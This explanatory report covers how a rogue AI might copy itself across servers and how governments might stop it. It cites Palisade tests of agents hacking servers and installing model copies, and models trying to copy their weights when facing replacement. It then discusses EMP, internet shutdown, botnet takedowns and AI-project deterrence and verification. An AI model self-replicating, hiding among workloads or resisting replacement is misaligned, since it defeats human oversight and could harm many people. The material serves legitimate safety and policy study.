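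A rogue AI (one acting outside human control in ways nobody intended) would be much harder to stop if it had copied itself onto other people's computers. The developer could switch off the copies on its own computers, but someone would have to find all the others.

### How well can models copy themselves?

To spread without help, an AI system has to obtain its own weights, find a computer that can run them, install everything there and keep its access. AISI tests these steps separately, with tasks such as buying computing time from a cloud provider or passing a financial company's identity checks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

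The models were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on a new computer and keeping access to it. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without being noticed. For example, if each of four steps had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed about 13% of the time.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In each run, they told an agent to break into a particular server and set up a model there. They counted the run as a success if the new copy answered questions. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table leaves out runs in which the model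 refused.

| Model that did the copying | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

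Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so their rates are probably out of date already.

The copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first instruction. But such chains were unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries, but an escaped AI could make repeated attempts.

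These servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one deliberate, fairly simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored its login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The agent also didn't have to find its target, which already had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding a server that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

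They also measured what models can do when told to, which is weak evidence of whether a model would try on its own. Other researchers have seen models attempt to copy their weights in staged situations, for instance after a model learned that it was about to be replaced. But according to Air and colleagues, AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

### Where could the copies run?

After the first few hours, the supply of vulnerable servers with the right chips would limit the AI's spread far more than the speed of copying would. In the Palisade experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. If every copy made another one each hour, a single copy would become more than 16 million within a day, and there are nowhere near that many suitable servers.

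Larger models need scarcer hardware. Qwen3.6-27B needs one data-center chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Qwen3.5-122B needs two newer ones, at $5 to $8 an hour. An AI with a trillion weights would need an eight-chip server for every copy. Most of these servers belong to companies that know where they are and monitor their use. So the most capable models, which would be the most dangerous opponents, have the fewest places to run.

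That helps a defender less than it might seem. These servers are built to move huge files and run models, so a stolen copy running on them looks a lot like a customer's workload. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. An AI with money could also rent chips openly under a false name. A copy that isn't running doesn't need chips and can be stored on a drive.

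An AI with open weights may not need to copy them from the machine it is running on. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it. Deleting every stolen copy would still leave the public one.

### An electromagnetic pulse

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a scientist at RAND, examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, threatens human survival or the American government, and can function without people to maintain its machines. He considers an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and a second AI sent to fight the first.

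A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth creates a very brief, strong electric field over a wide area. The field induces high voltages in wires, which can damage connected electronics. At full strength, it would produce about 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that the only way to learn how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse.

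He also estimates that each warhead's field would be strong enough over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, about the area of Iceland, which is less than people tend to imagine. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. By the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take about 1,500.

An electromagnetic pulse might disable power grids more reliably than computers, because long lines collect more of its energy. That could stop the AI by cutting off its electricity, but everyone else would lose power too. A backup on an unplugged drive in a metal cabinet would be one of the things most likely to survive, because it would have no cables to pick up the pulse. If the AI returned from such a backup, or had shielded robots, people would have to fight it without the computers, telephones and power stations they had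 just destroyed.

Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer judges that the pulse may not be viable. If the authorities know which data centers the AI is using, he thinks they would do better to cut power to those.

### Shutting down the internet

The goal of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer looks at three systems that keep it running.

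One option is to disrupt internet routing. Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and if the largest carriers all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To do this, the American government would need to control nearly all of these carriers at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.

The United States has some power over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organizations that run the 13 root servers at the top of this system have their headquarters there. But those servers have nearly 2,000 duplicates around the world, and other computers store enough of the information to keep most names working for about a day. The names exist mainly for people's convenience, and a program can use the numerical addresses directly, so losing the names might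 hurt people more than the AI.

The third possibility is to disconnect the cables. By one count, networks pass traffic to each other at more than 1,500 active exchange points. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the busiest of these could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and large companies' private lines would still carry some of it. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect everything in any useful time.

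Even an internet shutdown that worked perfectly wouldn't remove any copies, because a model that is already on a server, with its own weights and software, can keep running without a connection. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and the operators of power and water systems would lose a network they rely on, and the people searching for the copies would have to coordinate without it. The shutdown would therefore only give them more time to search, while the harm it caused grew every day.

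### Sending another AI

The last option is software that spreads through the same computers as the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

This could do much less damage than a pulse or a shutdown. The defenders would also have far more computing power, because they could give the hunter whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal its hardware one server at a time.

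Keeping control of the hunter is difficult. To beat an opponent that adapts, it may need as much freedom as the opponent has, and it could then become a second rogue AI. The more tightly its makers restrict it, the more likely it is to lose. An off switch for the vermin has a similar drawback, since the rogue AI might find and use it. Neither kind of software could reach a disconnected drive.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet and he calls them highly speculative. He suggests combining the options, starting with the AI tools, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because cutting connections traps the rogue copies but also keeps the AI tools from reaching them.

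He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios. His conclusion doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, or anything that requires long coordination with other governments, because he deliberately left these out. He also assumes a very capable AI. Ordinary security teams might be able to stop one like those Palisade tested, which usually fail even against undefended servers when they have to succeed repeatedly.

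### What happened to criminal networks

Nobody has had to remove a rogue AI that has copied itself across many computers, but police and companies have often tried to remove criminal software that spreads in a similar way. Three of the largest attempts show what a well-prepared, coordinated action can achieve.

Emotet was a program that infected computers through email and then sold other criminals access to them. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized control of several hundred servers from which the operators ran the network. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers in the ten months before the seizure. Infected computers then took their instructions from the police, who sent an update that removed Emotet in April. Despite this thorough removal, Emotet returned in November.

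Emotet returned through TrickBot, a criminal network it had once helped to spread. Computers still infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet. At least some of the people behind Emotet were free and still had its code, so they needed only a way to distribute it. The removal had lasted less than ten months, although Emotet came back smaller. By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines.

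TrickBot had survived its own takedown. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a court order against its control servers, while the US military's Cyber Command reportedly disrupted it separately. The operators rushed to set up new servers, but within about a week Microsoft said it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had found, old and new. TrickBot was infecting computers again within months, and its operators kept it running until early 2022, when they switched to newer tools. One of Microsoft's aims had been to protect the American election that November, which required disrupting TrickBot for only a few weeks.

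Microsoft missed one server in sixteen. If a defender did equally well against an AI that doubled its copies every 30 to 60 minutes, as in the Palisade tests, the AI would regain its original number in four doublings, or two to four hours, provided enough vulnerable servers were available. Even if the defender removed 99.9% of the copies, recovery would take only ten doublings, or 5 to 10 hours. Reaching every copy would be far harder, as would hitting every target in a strike on hundreds of data centers. Defenders would also have to close the security holes so that surviving copies couldn't spread to new servers.

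The LockBit group, which encrypted companies' files and demanded payment to unlock them, recovered fastest. In February 2024, an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized 34 servers and took over the group's website. Within a week, the group's leader had opened a new site and said the police had missed his backup servers. In 2022, an angry developer had also leaked the tool for building LockBit's software, so other criminals could make their own versions whatever happened to the group.

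Yet the operation did lasting harm to LockBit's business. The police published details about the criminals who rented its software, and later named the man they believed was its leader. The agency said that by May 2024 the number of criminals actively renting the software had fallen from 194 to 69. The group was still releasing new software in September 2025, but it was no longer dominant.

The Emotet operation was possible because the infected computers took orders from central servers, so whoever held those servers could tell every machine to delete the program. Copies of an AI that each carry their own weights would not need such orders. Damaging the AI's reputation, as happened to LockBit, wouldn't work either, because the copies would have no business partners to scare away. In all three cases, human operators rebuilt the network after the servers were gone, and police could at least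 try to arrest them. Any surviving copy of a capable enough AI could do the rebuilding itself, because it would contain both the software and the skill.

A large AI model needs scarce hardware, whereas Emotet could run on almost any office computer. This helps defenders, because the model's copies would be fewer and easier to spot while they were running.

### Who is behind the attack?

The police knew which networks they were after, but in a sudden crisis a government may not even know that its opponent is an AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise about this problem that they ran four times with different participants, beginning in spring 2025. Vermeer was a co-author.

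In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 people played senior American officials who advise the president. At the start, they learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had struck other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through the world's digital systems and begun taking over factories for unknown reasons.

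The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted the United States to respond forcefully and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess at the start would have ruled out the best response.

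Participants also moved toward more aggressive and disruptive measures because they feared further attacks. But in all four exercises they doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and they didn't know which ones to disconnect first. Once they knew that the opponent was an AI, their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Participants in one exercise pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate any of this.

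The organizers decided what the AI could do, so the exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is or whether any of these measures would work. They are better evidence of how experienced people would reason without knowing who had attacked them, since 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The scenario allows a week for identifying the attacker, which is plausible because OpenAI took about as long to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

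A worldwide act such as a nuclear pulse would be very hard to justify during that week, when the AI might be making most of its copies. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They settled on strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could begin all of these before identifying the attacker, and could reverse most of them if it was wrong.

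## How would the targeted state and its rivals respond?

A government that expects an attack on its AI projects can prepare for it, and one that has been attacked can retaliate or reorganize its work. Some of these responses shorten the attack's effect, because more of the capability survives or it returns sooner. Others only leave the attacker worse off, and the prospect of that may be enough to prevent the attack.

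### Preparing for an attack

The cheapest way to shorten the effect is to keep backups of the weights on disconnected drives.

Spreading the chips over more sites shortens the effect of an attack and means that a larger attack is needed to do the same damage. An attacker who can destroy ten sites would eliminate all the chips of a project with a single campus, but only half the chips of a project that had spread them evenly over 20 sites. But training a model across distant sites is slower, and the owner loses that time whether or not anyone attacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) says China is reportedly already training models across several data centers, although the approach still needs better ways for distant sites to update one model without waiting for each other.

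Burying a data center also does both, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it is too slow and expensive to be a solution. They estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and costs several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Suppose an ordinary campus takes two years and a buried one takes six. According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single site has been doubling every 10 months. If that continued, the record would rise about 28-fold during the extra four years of construction.

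This is a good argument about the largest training campuses, but it's weaker for a finished model, because a few servers that can run it would fit in an existing bunker. Rivals could also see the digging. A defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that a state could threaten to attack any project that tried to build a large underground data center. Outsiders can recognize a huge excavation more easily than an AI that does research by itself, so this red line would be clearer than most. But the attacker would have to justify bombing a construction site because of what might later be installed there.

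Secrecy mainly makes it less likely that an attack reaches every site. CSIS suggests that China may hide large clusters at aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where their power use would blend in, and that the United States might learn of major breakthroughs one to two years late. CSIS is guessing how a Chinese planner would think and doesn't claim to have found such sites. Secrecy can also backfire, since an attacker who suspects hidden sites may strike earlier or more widely.

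A threat to retaliate covers every site at once and takes almost no resources to make, but it leaves the data centers as easy to destroy as before. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation. The defender of MAIM called this "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilizing. If a rival tests the commitment with a small act of sabotage, the United States has to start a war or reveal that it was bluffing.

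Experts disagree about whether states should take these precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centers. Delaney adds that a state in favor of such a standoff could choose less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could look inside its projects and use hackers instead of missiles.

Several RAND researchers want nearly the opposite. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, keep the ability to retaliate, and publicly promise not to attack China's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient. Both camps are trying to prevent a war, but they disagree about whether vulnerable data centers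 would calm a frightened rival or tempt it to strike.

### After an attack

If a counterstrike hits the attacker's data centers, the attacker can't use the delay to pull ahead, though the target still doesn't get its lost chips back. An attacker that wanted to be first has then lost much of the gain. One that wanted nobody to have the capability might see it delayed in both countries, but the two would be at war.

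The target might also retaliate with sabotage of its own. One reader of Delaney's essay thought this would make a larger war less likely, because officials who wanted to respond could propose more hacking, which is easier to justify than missile strikes. The reader expected a few years of continual, low-level sabotage while both countries kept making progress. The sabotage would end when training became cheap enough to hide, or when defenses became too good for hackers and neither side was willing to use bombs.

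Military control of AI work would probably shorten the effect of an attack. Giving the surviving chips to one project can make up much of the loss, and the military can provide guarded sites and give the project priority for electricity. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role if China starts to sabotage American AI, although private companies make many of the decisions now. China would have less to change. According to CSIS, a Communist Party commission has overseen science and technology since 2023, and the vice premier who leads it also heads the group that directs semiconductor funding. Central control isn't always efficient, though. Iraq's covert nuclear program grew after the Osirak raid but wasted much of its money.

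An attack may also speed up the race by discrediting people in the target country who wanted to slow down. They would have to explain why their country should accept limits while a rival was bombing it. If the attacker kept its own AI program running, the target would probably conclude that the attacker wanted supremacy rather than safety. Delaney thinks the United States would likely escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead. He also thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

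Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An attack could therefore draw in a third country even if the two main rivals managed to contain the conflict between them.

### Can a threat work if an attack would bring only delay?

Abecassis, of MIRI, uses a standard distinction from deterrence theory to describe two ways a threat can prevent a project. Deterrence by denial makes the forbidden action look likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm, such as sanctions, that would outweigh the benefits of the action even if it succeeded. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is denial, and threatening to attack targets unrelated to AI is punishment.

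Abecassis says strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but it may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain. He doubts that a state would give up a chance at world dominance because a rival might delay it. Punishment could make the threat strong enough, but it would also make a wider war much more likely.

A simple calculation, with made-up values, shows when a threat of delay would be enough. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 100 and giving up the race at 0. Let q be the chance that a rival successfully attacks the project, R the value the project still has after the delay, and H any further harm from the attack, such as wasted money, deaths or a wider war. Racing is worthwhile if

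(1 − q) × 100 + q × (R − H) > 0

The table shows how likely a successful attack must be before the government would do better to give up.

| Value left after the delay (R) | Further harm (H) | Chance of a successful attack needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No chance below 100% is enough |
| 0 | 25 | More than 80% |
| 0 | 100 | More than 50% |
| 40 | 25 | No chance is enough |
| 40 | 100 | More than 63% |

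In the fourth row, the delayed project is still worth more than the harm the attack does, so even the certainty of an attack wouldn't deter the government. In the fifth row, the harm outweighs the delayed project's value, so the threat deters the government if the attack is likely enough to succeed.

The prospect of delay alone can deter a country when being first is what matters. If a country is eight months ahead and expects an attack to set it back 18 months, it would finish ten months behind a rival that kept going. R would then be close to zero, and the money spent before the attack might add enough to the loss to make racing not worthwhile. Abecassis adds that governments often dislike risk, so they might avoid an expensive project that would probably fail, even if its average payoff looked good.

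The threat is weaker when a government thinks its rival will race regardless, because giving up then means being dominated. If the government values giving up at −50 rather than zero, the required chance in the third row of the table rises from 50% to 75%. The threat also fails if the government thinks it's a bluff or expects to finish before the attack comes.

Abecassis gives some reasons why leaders may not calculate this way. Fear of an unprecedented technology could make them accept risks they would usually refuse. Because private companies do most of the work, a government might also let them continue for fear that interfering would ruin the country's chance of winning.

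### The argument over MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which they think works because seven conditions hold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough of the victim's weapons survive, and retaliation is almost sure to succeed. The weapons also don't escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. In their view, AI clearly doesn't meet the first three conditions or the last, and it's uncertain whether it meets the other three.

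Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this comparison misses the point. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before a rival finishes its project, rather than after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. The target also doesn't have to know who sabotaged it, because a developer may hesitate to start a project that someone is likely to ruin. They compare the arrangement to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The Iranian case matches MAIM's timing better than its danger, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do.

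This reply does not answer Wildeford and Delaney's main objection, which is that a state planning to sabotage its rival's AI can itself be deterred. In 2018, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If such a vague threat can deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it may deter the saboteur too. China's leaders might decide that possible American dominance later is less dangerous than nuclear war now.

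MAIM also requires people's attitudes to change, because they now regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect both attitudes to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different problem. A country loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. If those losses are about equal, the country might as well continue and hope that no attack comes. This is the first row of the table. In his later essay, Mazarr adds that a state able to reach superintelligence before anyone strikes could then block the attack, which gives it another reason to hurry.

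Rehman and colleagues also worry that constant readiness to attack would make each government study the other's AI work with near-paranoia and perhaps misread it, leading to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage to prevent it can be self-defense. They blame the danger of misjudgment on the race itself, and frightened states might indeed attack without any doctrine. But if officials follow a doctrine of preparing attacks in peacetime, they will have the means ready when someone misreads a report, so the doctrine could still increase the danger.

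One answer to the problem of equal losses is that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. If a state says it will attack only when AI takes over AI research completely, the rival has a reason to choose a safer method. A rival that continues anyway must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it builds defenses while refusing to negotiate, other states learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider how to respond.

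That claim is more modest than the claim that MAIM will prevent superintelligence, and easier to defend. But a government may harden its data centers simply because someone has threatened to bomb them. If its rivals take the hardening as proof of hostile intentions, they would be treating a reaction to the threat as a reason to carry it out.

### How likely is it?

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM describes what will actually happen. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. His estimate has three steps:

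1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States gets superintelligence (70%). A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice. But many influential people in China doubt that language models lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralize nuclear weapons.
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%). It could hardly trust an American promise of restraint, since nothing would enforce the promise afterward. But it would fear retaliation, and it might hope to catch up by stealing the model.
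3. If both happen, the United States backs down (60%). The American public cares more about avoiding a world war than about dominance, and China might agree to slow down too. But American leaders could see concessions as weakness, or dismiss the threat because earlier Chinese "final warnings" came to little.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, which he gets by multiplying the probabilities of three steps (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). He treats the steps as "largely independent", but also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response.

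Multiplying the figures is still correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it's hard to make such judgments consistently. China would be most likely to attack when it had reason to think the United States would give in. If Delaney's 60% for the last step is his estimate for ordinary circumstances, and the chance is 80% in the cases where China attacks, the total rises to 34%. If all three figures are general estimates, with no assumption about how the steps are linked, the chance that all three steps happen could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

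Another problem is that the second step is defined to include a delay of at least six months, so by Delaney's figures the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither number includes the possibility that China sabotages American AI without expecting to lose everything, or that the United States slows down before any attack.

The reader who expected years of low-level sabotage gave figures of 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. The 95% was for milder methods such as hacking, and the same reader put the chance of direct strikes at only about 20%. Another reader thought Delaney's first figure was much too high, because elderly Party leaders were unlikely to be so sure about something this outlandish. These are all personal judgments, and they differ mainly because people imagine different kinds of sabotage and different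 Chinese leaders.

### The reaction in China

The reaction to the CNAS report gave an early indication of how people in China might receive talk of an attack. In September 2026, commentators responded to press coverage that presented the report as a plan to bomb Chinese data centers. The state-run Global Times published a commentary that called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that ideas from a think tank with close ties to the US government could become official policy. It also said the affair showed that countries urgently needed to cooperate on AI.

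Hu Xijin, a former editor of that newspaper, went further. According to 世界新聞網's *美智庫提議軍事打擊中國數據中心*, he wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region first, then targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, and hoped it would do so before 2030, the Pentagon's forecast.

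Hu doesn't speak for the government, and he had a reason to sound fierce, since he said he was trying to prevent a war by making the consequences clear. A calmer commentary, 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't a government decision, but said that even discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere. It quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over what they might be used for. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a report from Taiwan, noted that the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

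None of these commentators suggested that China should slow its AI work to avoid an attack. This wasn't a fair test of deterrence, since no government had made a threat or offered anything in return. But Hu used a think tank's discussion to argue for a larger nuclear arsenal, which would make a later attack more dangerous for the attacker. The reaction suggests that if a state announced its red lines in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, the other side might see this as aggression, especially before the two sides had agreed on what counts as dangerous.

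### An American and a Chinese attacker

The United States and China face different choices. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. Destroying three million chips would have eliminated 65% of China's total but only 21% of the American total. American forces can also reach distant targets more easily than Chinese forces can, but they may not know where all the Chinese clusters are.

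Delaney doubts that American security is good enough to keep Chinese spies out, so China probably has a clearer view of American projects, but it would have trouble attacking them. He points out that if China used its long-range missiles for a conventional strike, the United States apparently couldn't tell that the strike wasn't nuclear. Hu's idea of putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile has the same flaw. American officials would have to decide how to respond before the missile landed, without knowing what it carried.

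A Chinese attacker therefore has a stronger reason to choose hacking or covert sabotage, which would probably cause a shorter delay. An American attacker has more ways to destroy hardware, but would risk retaliation against bases and data centers in Asia that China can reach with shorter-range missiles.

While the United States leads in AI, China has more reason to attack but fewer good ways to do it. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason, because it has little hope of competing in AI by other means. If China took the lead, the United States would have a motive for a large strike and better weapons to carry it out. But China's government can quickly concentrate its remaining chips in one project, and it may have hidden some of them.

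## What would have to continue after the intervention?

A country that has lost its AI chips can make or buy more, and its engineers can learn to do the same work with fewer. To keep a capability from coming back, someone would have to monitor chips, training runs and research for as long as the danger lasted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty in 15 articles that covers all three. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would begin with an agreement between worried governments rather than an attack, but many of its provisions would also block the ways a capability could return after an attack.

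### What the draft treaty would control

Article IV would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

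Inspectors can't count operations from outside a building, so the treaty controls the chips. Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

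Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making the chips. The coalition could also cap yearly production so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave. Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips are doing by measuring power use and network traffic and by repeating some of the computations owners report. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

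These controls suit an intervention that comes before anyone has trained the dangerous model. If a trained model survives, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use it. That is much harder than detecting a large training run, and Scher and colleagues think it might become impossible as models improve. They didn't restrict existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. AI systems have become considerably stronger since then, so a treaty signed now might have to restrict the use of some of them.

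### Which checks already work?

Inspectors could use some methods today. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has put over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment, and it could presumably train people to do similar work in data centers. Sales records are useful too, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In late 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages to the company's servers.

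Chips that reliably report what they are computing, or refuse to run without a license, are still proposals. A 2024 CNAS report estimated that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a government secretly trying to cheat. As of late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Researchers have also proposed ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model without revealing the data, but these aren't ready to be used for enforcing a treaty either. For now, a government that wanted to be sure others were complying would need inspectors on site.

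Finding undeclared chips is harder than watching declared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements and finds that they pay less attention to undeclared chips than to declared ones. In one test, a program that looks for data centers in satellite pictures found every one above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its size. A building with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

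These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult. They relied on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they need to find the hidden stock only once, and those chips will wear out or become obsolete. It also warns that checks a highly capable AI couldn't defeat may be very difficult to build, which is a reason to set them up early.

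### How long would a cheater need?

Barnett and Scher list open questions about breakout time. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to make an H100-class chip without foreign help, how quickly a state could build a secret data center, and how much performance it would lose by making AI chips in older factories. They also ask how long breakout time needs to be for other countries to step in.

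The treaty's figures roughly indicate how long a hidden cluster would need to train a model. If 16 H100s take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, one would take 32 years. Training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the speculative estimate for Grok 4, would take one H100 about 16,000 years. The table shows how long larger clusters would take, assuming that better methods divide the number of operations needed by three each year.

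| Hidden H100s | Training time now | Three years later | Six years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 months | 3 weeks | 19 hours |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 7 months | 8 days |
| 100 | 160 years | 6 years | 11 weeks |

At first, a cluster small enough to escape satellites would be too slow to matter. Three years later, 1,000 hidden chips could produce the dangerous capability in seven months, and after six years they could do it in about a week, if they still worked. The treaty's inspection procedure could take up most of that week, because an accused government has up to five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors once the coalition has ordered an inspection.

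The coalition also couldn't order an inspection unless every member of its Executive Council agreed. Since the council would start with only the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country could still act on its own intelligence, but without having inspected the site.

An attack that destroyed most chips and the factories that make them would lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They prefer guarding the chips, because people could keep using them and monitoring looks feasible. If an attack had destroyed the chips, inspectors could concentrate on the factories and on whatever the owner had hidden.

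### Why a fixed limit wears out

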